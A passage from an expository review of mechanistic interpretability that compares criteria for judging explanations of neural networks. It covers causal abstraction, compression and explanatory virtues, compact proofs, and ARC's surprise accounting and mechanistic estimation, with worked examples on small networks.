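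In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both teams had missed. Each matrix in the networks rearranges a small set of vectors. For permutations of four items, for example, the vectors point to the corners of a tetrahedron, and each matrix moves corners to corners. A neuron that depends only on where one corner goes gets its value from a matrix, and that value is the same for every permutation in a coset. This explains why one team saw representations and the other saw cosets.

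To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues used each to prove a minimum accuracy for the networks. For five items, their account let them prove that 45% of the networks were at least 95% accurate, in a third of the time needed to check every input. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier accounts alone. This is good evidence that the new account is more complete, although more than half of the networks have no 95% guarantee.

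The outcome is more encouraging than the counts for XOR, because the two seemingly rival accounts each turned out to be part of a better one. Establishing this took a different kind of test, since interventions had supported the coset account without revealing what it left out.

### Choosing between explanations that pass

One response is to restrict the map. Most research on causal abstraction already allows only linear maps, and Sutter and colleagues' results give this practice some support. The Pythia model with 410 million weights began to solve the name task after about 3,000 training steps. A linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's ability, whereas the most flexible map scored nearly 100% throughout. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them towards linear maps, but that they cannot justify this intuition formally. They recommend deciding case by case.

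Some small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols are known exceptions to linearity, because they store the sequences in a way that no linear map can recover. Geiger and colleagues know of no such case in a pretrained language model, but they expect researchers will have to deal with more complex arrangements, and they cite two 2026 studies of the shapes that networks form naturally. An even narrower rule, which permits only rotations, has a different defect, because under it an algorithm could fit one network but not an equivalent one. Rescaling a hidden unit, as with h₁ in the XOR network, leaves every output unchanged but stretches the space of activations, so directions that were at right angles may no longer be.

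Linear maps don't guarantee a single answer either, since both algorithms for the adding network passed with them. We could exclude the rival algorithm there by forbidding maps that rely on units with no effect on the output. Similarly, Méloux and colleagues recommend that an explanation account for all of a network's states and give causal reasons for anything it leaves out. This would help, but the simple version of the rule would not exclude the rival if the third unit had a tiny effect on the output.

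Another response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also ask why we should reject a completely different account just because it involves one more unit. Fit and simplicity can also conflict. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that judges whether two objects are the same and errs on only one pair, treating two different objects as the same. An algorithm with a special rule for that pair fits perfectly. The ordinary algorithm fits slightly worse, but we can say that the network makes a mistake only if we use the ordinary algorithm. Whether simplicity can be measured well enough to justify choosing it is a separate question.

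Geiger and colleagues prefer to test whether an explanation generalises. They accept the theorem and its consequence that, with unrestricted maps, networks implement a great many algorithms, but they deny that every true statement of this kind explains much. They think it would be hard to ask for more than a causal abstraction if we wanted to explain only one fixed set of inputs and outputs. Usually, though, we want to know what a system will do with inputs we have not tried, or after further training. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair, we expect the same child to succeed with arrows that point up or down. An explanation that relies on variables unrelated to how the system works gives us no reason to expect success on new inputs.

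Two studies suggest that this test works. A flexible map scored low when Sutter and colleagues tested it on sentences with names that were not in its training data. Geiger and colleagues cite a study in which models had to determine whether a price lay between two numbers. Researchers who had located the relevant variables with linear maps could better predict whether a model would still be right when the price was in Turkish lira.

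Generalisation is the best of these responses because it gives a reason to reject the maps that fit untrained networks, but it does not always leave only one explanation. Both algorithms for the adding network work for all non-negative numbers, so new inputs of that kind cannot distinguish between them. Someone also has to decide which new inputs matter, as with any criterion based on prediction.

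We could instead accept that a network has several correct explanations. Méloux and colleagues suggest that this may be reasonable if we want to predict or control the network. They compare it to physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics make the same predictions from different starting points. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that the best explanation depends on the reader's purposes and how much precision they need. Accepting several explanations works well when they differ in level of detail. For example, "OR and not AND" is a coarser description of the XOR network than one that gives the exact value of h₁, so we can keep both. It works less well if we want to know which two digits a network adds first, because the two answers contradict each other.

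Ayonrinde and Jaburi nevertheless maintain that each network has one ideal explanation of its behaviour, given in terms of its learned internal structures. They adapt the well-known argument that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not approximately true. They first argue that networks predict new data so well that it would be a miracle if their internal structures did not correspond to something in the world. They then argue that if a researcher's explanation correctly predicts the activations in every layer, including after interventions, it would be a miracle if the explanation did not approximately describe those structures.

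This is a reasonable argument that trained networks contain something to discover. But the claim that the ideal explanation is unique comes in a single sentence at the end, with almost no separate argument, and the evidence is against it. An explanation's fit is no miracle if thousands of others fit equally well, or if a flexible enough map would have made it fit an untrained network. The computational trace is unique for any input, but researchers disagree about how to group its steps into the variables of a shorter algorithm.

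## Explanatory as short and hard to vary

Thousands of causal explanations can fit the same small network, so researchers need other criteria for choosing among them. Two common suggestions are that a good explanation is short and that changing its details would stop it from explaining the network.

### Explanation as compression

Wilkenfeld (2019) argues in *Understanding as Compression* that we understand something when we have compressed the information about it into a form our minds can use. One example is a student who memorised a long logic proof for an exam and would have been lost if he had forgotten one step. A logician remembers the strategy and a few rules, and can rebuild the proof from them. On this view, one person understands something better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate description.

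Wilkenfeld measures shortness by the minimum description length principle, which adds two quantities:

total length = L(H) + L(data given H)

Here H is a hypothesis about the pattern in the data, and L is the number of bits needed to write something down. The second term is the number of bits needed to describe whatever H leaves out. A million alternating 0s and 1s take a million bits to list, but the rule "alternate, starting with 0" takes very few.

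One objection to treating explanation as compression is that zipping a network's weights gives a shorter description that still reproduces every output but explains nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this and say that explanations are the compressions that facilitate understanding. That is probably true, but it would be circular as a definition of "explanatory". Wilkenfeld avoids the circle by counting a compression only if a person could use it to reconstruct the information. But the definition then depends on a human reader, as the simulation tests do, and we would have to specify who that reader is and how long they have.

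Counting the bits in a description can't replace judging whether a reader can understand it. Wilkenfeld discusses systems of logic that have only one connective, the Sheffer stroke, which means "not both". These are more unified than ordinary systems but harder to understand. We can see this with the XOR network if we write each operation before its inputs, which avoids brackets. With AND, OR and NOT, the description "OR and not AND" takes 8 symbols from a set of 5, or about 18.6 bits. With the Sheffer stroke alone, a description of the same outputs takes 11 symbols from a set of 3, or about 17.4 bits. The second description takes fewer bits but is much harder to read.

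### Measuring power and depth

Some philosophers have tried to measure the strength of an explanation without first settling what an explanation is. Schupbach and Sprenger (2011), in *The Logic of Explanatory Power*, treat a hypothesis h as powerful to the extent that it makes the explanandum e less surprising. They list seven conditions that such a measure should meet, and prove that only one formula meets them all:

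power = [Pr(h given e) − Pr(h given not-e)] / [Pr(h given e) + Pr(h given not-e)]

The result ranges from −1, when h rules out e, to 1, when h guarantees e. It is 0 when h does not change the probability of e.

For example, let e be "the XOR network outputs 1", and let the four possible input pairs be equally likely. The hypothesis "at least one input is 1" is true in both cases where the output is 1 and in one of the two cases where it is 0, so its power is (1 − 0.5)/(1 + 0.5), or 1/3. "Exactly one input is 1" scores 1, and "the first input is 1" scores 0. All three scores seem reasonable.

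Schupbach and Sprenger restrict the measure to hypotheses that we already know would explain e if true. Without this restriction, a falling barometer would score highly as an explanation of a storm. *Causal Explanatory Power* amends the measure to cover only causes and then drops the restriction.

The measure is less useful for networks because any account that guarantees the output scores 1. Both the activations in the last hidden layer and the computational trace guarantee it. Length doesn't affect the score, because one of the seven conditions is that adding an irrelevant claim to a hypothesis leaves its power unchanged.

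Roche and Sober (2022), in *Purely Probabilistic Measures of Explanatory Power*, show that the problem goes beyond this formula. They prove that five measures, no two of which always give the same ranking, all share a bias towards the most recent cause. Suppose you throw a baseball, and it hits a window at 65 mph and breaks it. Adding your throw to an explanation that cites the impact never raises the score, although it tells us more about why the window broke. They also note that some philosophers think explanatory power has several independent dimensions, and that anyone who agrees may doubt a single number could capture it.

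In *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, Hitchcock and Woodward (2003) instead measure depth, and count a generalisation as deeper if it continues to hold under a wider range of interventions on the system it describes. Galileo's law relates the time an object takes to fall to the height it falls from, but it fails on Mars. Newton's laws include the planet's mass and radius as variables, so they still hold if we change either. Isolated successes add little depth. Hitchcock and Woodward construct a version of Galileo's law that is right at a few chosen heights and wrong at those in between, and deny that it explains anything.

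This gives sensible results for the XOR network. "The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1" holds for all four combinations of inputs, and the tent function holds for any change to the inputs, but neither holds if the weights change. A formula that includes the weights as variables still does, so it is the deepest of the three. For a language model, however, the formula with the widest range is the complete one, with billions of weights filled in. Depth alone would favour that formula, so we also need something like shortness to penalise its length.

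### The explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi combine these ideas in their Explanatory Virtues Framework (2025), a list of properties they think make an explanation more likely to be true. They give formulas for most of the properties so that different researchers can compute the same quantities. In the table, E is an explanation, x is the observed data, and xᵢ is one observation.

| Virtue | Meaning | Formula |
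|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How probable E makes the data | P(x given E) |
| Precision | How narrowly E's predictions are concentrated | Average of log P(x given E) over possible data |
| Co-explanation | How much better E predicts the observations together than one by one | log P(x given E) − Σ log P(xᵢ given E) |
| Unification | The same, for data we might observe | Average co-explanation over possible data |
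| Description length | How many bits it takes to write E down, given background knowledge B | L(E given B) |
| Hard-to-varyness | Whether small edits to E make it worse | E is a local maximum of log P(x given E) − k(E), where k measures complexity |

The last virtue, being hard to vary, comes from the physicist David Deutsch. A Greek myth explains winter by the sadness of the goddess Demeter while her daughter is in the underworld. We could replace the characters and keep the same predictions, which we can't do with the details of the explanation that the Earth's axis is tilted, because each one contributes to the prediction.

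The framework also includes consistency, appeal to general laws, and fruitfulness, which is accuracy on data nobody had when the explanation was proposed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness, and hard-to-varyness the most important.

We can try two of the formulas on the XOR network. Let each input be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, which gives 121 possible inputs. Suppose our language has 32 symbols, so that each takes 5 bits, and again needs no brackets. The following descriptions all give the right output for all 121 inputs:

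| Description | Symbols | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| A list of the outputs | 121 | 605 |
| ReLU(ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)) | 14 | 70 |
| x₁ + x₂ − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 12 | 60 |
| 1 − abs(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 8 | 40 |

The second description is the network's own formula. It is easy to vary because two of its three ReLUs have no effect on these inputs. Deleting them gives the third description, which is 10 bits shorter and just as accurate. The fourth description, the tent function, is the shortest.

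The third and fourth descriptions are both hard to vary by the definition, if we consider one edit at a time. Deleting any symbol from either gives a wrong answer or a meaningless formula, and no other single edit makes them shorter. So the definition rules out the network's own formula but doesn't distinguish between the other two. The fourth, the tent function, is shorter, but the third follows the network more closely, since its two parts, x₁ + x₂ and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), are the activations of the two hidden units. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would check that an explanation describes the real mechanism before comparing virtues, which would favour the third.

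The formula for co-explanation works less well. Each description in the table gives every output a probability of 1, so its co-explanation is log 1 − Σ log 1 = 0. The list, which treats every input separately, therefore scores the same as the tent function, even though the tent function covers them all with one rule. A vaguer account can score higher. One such account is that the network computes either XOR or its opposite, with equal probability. On the four original inputs, this gives each output a probability of 1/2 and all four together a probability of 1/2, so its co-explanation is −1 − (−4) = 3 bits. The formula measures how much an explanation makes observations depend on one another, which is different from explaining them with a single principle.

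### Rating the methods

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the framework to rate four methods of explaining networks by how far each method takes the virtues into account. The ratings don't measure whether any particular explanation is right.

Clustering sorts inputs or activations into groups and uses a typical member of each group as a guide to how the network handles the rest. This is simple and testable, but it doesn't identify causes, and outliers can make it unreliable on new data.

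A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations in a layer as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers then try to say what each feature represents. The method does well on accuracy and testability, and partly well on co-explanation, because it uses one dictionary for all inputs. However, its explanations are easy to vary, because researchers could change some features with little effect on the original network's output, and they tend to enlarge the dictionary without a clear reason.

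Causal circuit analysis, which matches a circuit in the network to a simpler algorithm, is good at identifying causes and producing testable claims. Its main weakness is that researchers usually study one circuit at a time and rarely look for what circuits have in common or for general laws about which ones networks will form.

Compact proofs are the best available way to make "short and hard to vary" precise. This method turns an explanation of a network into a proof that the network achieves some minimum accuracy, and it scores an explanation higher when the proof is shorter and the guaranteed accuracy is higher. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger networks.

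These ratings are judgements on a three-level scale, and the raters are not entirely impartial, since Jaburi has worked on compact proofs. But the criticisms are specific enough to act on. Ayonrinde and others had already switched from scoring sparse autoencoders by the number of active features to scoring them by the number of bits needed to describe those features. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, this discouraged unnecessary feature splitting and gave a principled way to choose the dictionary size. The preferred explanation can therefore depend on which reasonable measure of simplicity is used, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the right measure for interpretability is still an open question.

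### Separating the network from the reader

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, try to separate the part of description length that depends on the reader from the part that doesn't. They describe a network as a diagram of components joined by wires, and define its compositional description length as

L = L(diagram) + Σ L(component) + L(interpretation)

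The first two terms are structural, meaning they depend only on the network and how we divide it up. The last term measures how hard it is to relate the components to concepts the reader has. It varies between readers and is larger when the components are unlike anything the reader knows.

An explanation must also be faithful. Gauderis and colleagues require it to contain enough detail to reconstruct what each component does, within a tolerance that the user sets. This excludes descriptions such as "a mathematical function", which are true of every component. Among the explanations that meet this requirement, they prefer the shortest.

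The example is a small network that takes 64 input features and identifies an animal and its colour. Each weight counts as 8 bits, and each component or wire counts as 16 bits.

| Way of dividing the network | Weights | Components and wires | Structural cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One undivided component | 256 | 3 | 2,096 bits |
| Separate outputs for animal and colour, with shared processing | 208 | 10 | 1,824 bits |
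| Separate processing for animal and colour | 200 | 9 | 1,744 bits |

The last version is the shortest and also seems the easiest to understand, because we can study how the network recognises colour without thinking about animals.

This won't always happen, because a new division can lower the structural cost but use components that are harder to interpret. Under Gauderis and colleagues' parsimony criterion, a new division is better only if it saves at least as much structural cost as it adds in interpretation cost. Applying the criterion requires a measurement of the interpretation cost, which they don't provide. In the example, they judge that separating the two tasks does not increase it.

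They suggest choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to the kinds of structure people find easier to interpret. If the code ranks structures exactly as the reader would, shortening the structure's description always improves the total as well. The proposal clarifies what we need to measure about the reader, but somebody still has to find out how the reader would rank the structures.

### The choice of language and weights

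The length of the structural description also depends on the code. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that their code is naive, and say that the exact number of bits it assigns matters less than which version is shorter. But changing the number of bits can also change which version is shorter. If we assign 1 bit to each weight instead of 8, the version with separate processing, which had seemed the best explanation, takes 344 bits, while the undivided network, which explains nothing, takes 304.

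Wilkenfeld says that the choice of language matters little if the language is expressive enough and the data are rich enough. The usual reason is that a fixed set of instructions can translate between two such languages, so the lengths they give differ by at most the length of those instructions, which is negligible for a huge dataset. But two explanations of the same network may differ in length by less than the length of the instructions, and then which one is shorter can depend on the language.

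The virtues can also conflict. Hitchcock and Woodward note that a simple formula for how a plant's height depends on water and fertiliser may be more accurate than a deeper theory of plant growth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow the example of conspiracy theories, which connect many facts, including ones that the official account doesn't explain, but are much less simple. We can rank one explanation above another if it is at least as good on every virtue and better on at least one. Otherwise we have to weight the virtues, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi let the weights depend on the researcher's purposes.

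Accuracy and description length are a partial exception, because we can measure both in bits and add them, as the minimum description length principle does. Surprise accounting builds on a similar idea. But which explanation has the lower total depends on how many observations we include. For the XOR network's four original inputs, listing the outputs takes 20 bits in the 32-symbol language, and the tent function takes 40. For the 121 inputs, the tent function's total is much lower than the list's.

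With enough observations of a large network, a printout of its weights becomes shorter than a brief, imperfect description plus its corrections. A billion weights at 8 bits each take 8 billion bits. Suppose a one-page description leaves an average of 1 bit of each output unexplained. After 8 billion outputs, the page and its corrections are longer than the weights. Weather scientists have a limited number of observations, but anyone with a network can generate as many outputs as they like. Gauderis and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the tolerance for error first and then minimising length. The result then depends heavily on the tolerance the user chooses. A strict tolerance may rule out every description much shorter than the weights, while a loose one admits short descriptions that miss most of what the network does.

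## Explanatory as supporting proofs and deductive estimates

We can also judge an explanation of a network by what the explanation lets us deduce. If we understand why a network gets 99% of its answers right, we should be able to prove that figure, or at least estimate it, without running the network on every input. A better explanation should make the deduction shorter or its result more accurate. The property being explained is usually one number that summarises the network's behaviour, such as its accuracy or average loss.

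### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on small transformers that pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They trained 151 of them, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, few enough to check them all.

Each proof by Gross and colleagues combines a program that calculates a number b from a network's weights with a mathematical argument that b is never higher than the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the program on a network therefore proves that its accuracy is at least b. The record of this calculation makes up most of the proof, so they measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations.

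Two kinds of proof require no understanding of the network. One is to run it on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes very long, and the other is to state that the accuracy is at least 0%, which takes no work but is useless. To do better, Gross and colleagues first worked out how the networks choose a number. A transformer's attention weights set how much each part of the input contributes to the output. In these networks, the order of the numbers hardly matters. Larger numbers get more attention (50 gets about 3.4 times as much as 49), and the network copies the number that gets the most.

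They turned these facts into 102 ways to construct a proof. The table shows four of them, with averages over the 151 networks. The last column gives an estimate of how many free parameters someone who accepts the explanation would still need in order to describe the network.

| What the proof uses | Operations | Proven accuracy | Unexplained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (checks every input) | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
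| The output combines separate contributions, and order hardly matters | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Also, attention depends mainly on a number's size | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| The same, but ignoring that some contributions barely vary | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

The 95.3% proof needs about 4 million times fewer operations than checking every input. It only checks inputs with at most three different numbers, because a network that is right on all of these is also right on the inputs that mix them. The last two rows show that one extra piece of understanding can double the guarantee with about the same amount of computation.

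The accuracy of the explanation also matters. Some of the proofs assume that attention depends only on a number's size, which is nearly true of every network, but more so of some than others. Where the assumption was more accurate, proofs of the same length tended to give better guarantees, though even the clearest trend explained only 41% of the variation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers can use such proofs to evaluate any causal explanation, however they arrived at it. Researchers compared the rival accounts of the permutation networks this way.

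However, the method doesn't give a single ranking, because the shorter of two proofs may give the worse guarantee. Gross and colleagues found that guarantees got worse as proofs got shorter, mainly because small errors add up. Approximating the whole table of attention scores caused little error. But the network computes this table by multiplying several matrices, and when they approximated each matrix separately, the worst possible error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless.

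This happens because a proof has to allow for the worst case. Suppose 10,000 terms in a sum are each wrong by 0.01. If all the errors have the same sign, the total is wrong by 100. If their signs are unrelated, it is typically wrong by about 1. To use the smaller figure in a proof, we would have to prove that the errors mostly cancel.

### Assuming no structure until someone finds some

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation working on AI safety theory, supported this project but doubts that proofs will work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proof is too strict a standard, because it is very hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are 0. A tenth is still the obvious estimate, because nobody has found a pattern that favours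 any digit.

ARC wants to apply the same reasoning to networks. We assume that the parts of a network are unrelated except where someone has pointed out a connection, and we revise the estimate if someone finds another. ARC first called the result a heuristic explanation and now prefers "mechanistic estimate", meaning one deduced from the network's weights and structure instead of inferred from sampled runs. In the example with 10,000 errors, we would assume that the signs are unrelated and get a mechanistic estimate of about 1 for the error.

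For the networks that pick the largest number, ARC produced an estimate that roughly follows the reasoning of the 95.3% proof. The estimate came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven guarantees did. But an estimate isn't certain to be right about these networks, as the proofs are, and it can be badly wrong if everyone has overlooked an important connection. ARC hopes that a thorough enough search for structure will make such errors unlikely.

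### Counting surprise

A wild guess could also be close to the truth, so ARC needs a way to tell a good estimate from a lucky one. Its main proposal is surprise accounting, which measures how surprising a network's behaviour is once we have the explanation:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries 1 bit. The first term counts the coincidences that the explanation relies on, such as a check that could just as easily have failed. The second term counts whatever the explanation leaves to chance. The two terms correspond to the length of a proof and the quality of its guarantee, but we can add them because both are in bits.

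ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. It has eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE, and two halves. Each half combines the same eight inputs through seven AND or OR gates until one value is left, and a final gate combines the two values. NOT gates, which flip a value, sit on some of the connections. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. ARC considers four explanations, each of which builds on the one before:

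1. **No explanation.** Each output could have been TRUE or FALSE, so the total is 256 × log₂ 2 = 256 bits.

2. **The final gate is an OR.** An OR gate outputs FALSE only when both of its inputs are FALSE, so for random inputs it outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time. The gate could have been an AND, so this observation costs 1 bit. The total is 1 + 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 107.25 bits.

3. **The NOT gates form a pattern.** Each connection in one half has a counterpart in the other. For connections that come straight from the inputs, exactly one of the two has a NOT gate. For later connections, either both do or neither does. This makes the two halves tend to disagree. The correlation between counterparts starts at −1 and halves at each layer, because a pair of gates preserves the disagreement only if one is an AND and the other an OR. It is −0.125 at the final gate, which therefore outputs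 TRUE with probability 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125. There are 15 pairs of connections, at 1 bit each. The total is 16 + 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 107.17 bits.

4. **The AND and OR gates form a pattern too.** Wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR. There are seven such pairs, which cost 7 bits. The two halves are now exact opposites, so one of them is always TRUE and the final OR gate must output TRUE. The total is 23 + 0 = 23 bits.

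The pattern of NOT gates hardly lowers the total, since describing it takes 15 bits and saves about 15.1. The pattern is still worth noticing because the 23-bit explanation depends on it.

No better explanation should exist, because ARC made the circuit by choosing one half at random and then building its exact opposite. A circuit with randomly chosen gates would have all of these features only once in 2²³ (about 8.4 million) attempts. ARC generalises from this case that if the total surprise matches the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour, we have no reason to expect a better explanation.

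Surprise accounting also handles some of the trivial explanations that caused trouble for other definitions. A complete set of computational traces would prove that the circuit always outputs TRUE, but it would contain 256 separate coincidences, so it would score no better than no explanation. It seems right that a lookup table can still be the best explanation of a network that has only memorised its answers, if no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

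### A network with ten weights

In January 2026, ARC applied the method to trained networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks. One family finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks are recurrent, meaning they read the numbers one at a time and update the same hidden units after each.

The smallest network that ARC discusses has two hidden units and ten weights. Its list contains only two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so the second-largest is simply the smaller one. ARC also constructed a perfect version by hand, which is easier to follow:

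p = ReLU(x₀),  q = ReLU(−x₀)

u = ReLU(x₁ − p + q),  v = ReLU(p − q − x₁)

score for position 0 = u − v,  score for position 1 = v − u

Since p − q always equals x₀, u − v equals x₁ − x₀. Position 0 therefore gets the higher score exactly when x₀ is the smaller number.

The trained network has the same pattern of positive and negative weights, but their sizes differ, and it is wrong about once in 13,000 random inputs. To explain this error rate, let D be the score for position 1 minus the score for position 0. D should be positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is. The possible inputs form a plane, which the network's ReLUs divide into six regions. In each region,

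D = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on the region. In four regions the two coefficients differ, but in a direction that never gives D the wrong sign. The other two regions contain the line x₀ = x₁, where D has to change sign, so a₀ and a₁ need to be equal there. They are equal to within about 1 part in 2¹¹. This leaves a thin sliver between the line where D changes sign and the line where it should. The sliver covers about 1/(2π × 2¹¹) of the plane, or 1 part in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to get this close.

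ARC counts the surprise as follows:

| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Rescale the hidden units, which leaves every output unchanged | 0 |
| Check the signs of all 10 weights, and whether each of the 4 weights between hidden units is larger than 1 in size | 14 |
| Deduce the formula for D | 0 |
| Check which coefficient is larger in four regions | 4 |
| Check that the coefficients agree to 1 part in 2¹¹ in two regions | 22 |
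| Error rate, given all of the above | about 0 |
| Total | about 40 |

ARC counts a network as fully understood when someone has a mechanistic estimate whose total surprise, in bits, is no greater than the bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. It thinks the ten-weight network plausibly meets this standard, because training probably had to make the coefficients almost equal in the two regions that needed 22 bits. But ARC never measures the bits of optimisation, so this conclusion depends on a judgement about how many there were.

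The explanation works by checking the regions one by one, which would fail for deeper networks. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so the surprise would soon exceed the number of bits in the weights, which is the most optimisation that training could have put into them.

### Where understanding ran out

The next network has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is 98.5% accurate. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to avoid checking every region, and produced two estimates of the network's accuracy that were roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure than in the ten-weight case.

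ARC did not manage this for a network with 432 weights that reads ten numbers in sequence and finds the second-largest with 95.3% accuracy, but it did work out what 5 of the 16 hidden units do. One approximately stores the largest number so far, ignoring the most recent. Another stores how much the most recent number exceeds that maximum. The other three compute similar maximums, two of which also leave out an earlier number. This is a sensible approach because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest. ARC used the same idea to build a network by hand with 22 hidden units, which was 99% accurate.

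ARC still regards its explanation of the trained network as incomplete. Most of the other 11 hidden units have many strong connections, which makes them harder to separate. ARC could not match most of the trained units to those in its own design, and it had not worked out how the errors in its approximations combine. It therefore could not deduce the network's accuracy from what it knew. By ARC's standard, the five units are only a start because nobody can tell how much of the network's 95.3% accuracy they account for, though many researchers would count them as a success for interpretability.

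ARC challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation. Nobody appears to have done so yet. In a talk on 31 August, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, ARC researcher Hilton (2026) still described this kind of target as surprisingly difficult. Language models can easily do the tasks that these networks learn, so ARC considers understanding such networks practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model.

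### Matching random sampling

The challenge comes from a broader conjecture in ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) that, given the right explanation, deduction can always estimate a network's average output at least as well as sampling. To estimate the average by sampling, we run the network on N random inputs and take the mean. If the outputs have variance V, the expected squared error is V/N.

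Sampling is especially bad at finding rare events. Suppose a network behaves catastrophically only when three independent conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, and we would need about 10¹⁸ runs to observe one. Someone who knew the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, using about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the results. ARC hopes to use such estimates to train models to avoid dangerous behaviour that never occurs during ordinary training.

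ARC calls its conjecture the matching sampling principle. In its first version, every network design has an estimator, and every network of that design has an explanation, no longer than a fixed multiple of the network's weights. For any N, an estimator that receives the weights and the explanation must:

- take no more time than a fixed multiple of N runs of the network;
- have a squared error of at most V/N;
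- be mechanistic.

The flaw is that the explanation can contain the answer. If the average output is 0.49, the explanation can be "0.49", and the estimator can return that number.

ARC's repair is to ask a question that the explanation cannot anticipate. It divides the network's input into two parts, c and x. Somebody draws c at random, and the estimator has to give the average output over x for that c. The explanation must be the same for every c. The requirement on the error becomes

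average over c of (estimate − true average over x)² ≤ (average over c of the variance over x)/N

The XOR network illustrates the difference. Let both inputs be random numbers between 0 and 1. The average output is 2/3, so "2/3" would be a perfect explanation under the first version. In the repaired version, let c be x₁. The average output over x₂ is then 1/2 + x₁ − x₁², which is 1/2 when x₁ is 0 and 3/4 when x₁ is 1/2. "2/3" no longer works, but someone who knows that the network computes a tent function can derive the right formula. An explanation could still list the answer for every c, but if c had enough possible values, the list would exceed the length limit.

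The principle is plausible because large discrepancies happen for a reason. Suppose a circuit with 100 inputs looks as if it should output 1 half the time but does so 49% of the time. Several gates may reuse the same inputs, which the explanation can point out. Or perhaps only the first 10 inputs matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation can then say which inputs matter, and the estimator can check the combinations itself.

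This is an argument from intuition, and ARC has not proved the principle. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) calls a closely related conjecture bold. If true, the conjecture would let us estimate, for example, how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the networks' strategies, without having them play. It is also uncertain whether a suitable explanation exists and, if it does, whether anyone can find it. ARC has a second version of the principle about finding the explanation, in which a program builds it while the network trains and takes about as long as the training.

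### Random networks

The best evidence for the principle so far comes from untrained networks, whose weights are random. Wu and colleagues estimated the average output of such networks on random inputs without running them.

The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it. For example, if the weighted sum entering a unit follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average output of its ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Sampling would take about 21,000 runs to reduce the typical error to 1% of this value. In a real network, the sums depend on one another and don't follow exact bell curves, so the method tracks their means, their correlations and a limited number of quantities that measure departures from a bell curve.

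In theory, the best version is faster than sampling by a factor of n, the number of units per layer, for wide networks with a fixed number of layers when the required error is small enough. The proof covers units that apply a polynomial, but the main experiments used ReLU. With 256 units per layer and the same number of operations, the best versions had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling in networks with 2 hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less in networks with 4. In networks with 8 hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

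The method did particularly well on rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that a unit in the final layer would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. With that much computation, sampling is worse than guessing 0 for probabilities below about 1 in 5,695, but the method had a typical error of under 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than that.

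These impressive results are for random networks, which have learned nothing, so the only behaviour to explain is how random weights transform an input. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction whose remaining steps, one for each step of training, have yet to be done. In a trained network, particular departures from a bell curve can become much more important, and the method would need a way to identify which ones to track. The comparison with sampling also counts arithmetic operations rather than running time, and in practice ARC's calculations often took longer than sampling because ARC had not optimised its code.

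In May 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge, which invited outsiders to improve on these methods. According to AIcrowd, contestants receive the weights of random networks and must estimate the average value of every unit within a fixed limit on computation. They can use any method, but ARC strongly expected the best ones to avoid sampling.

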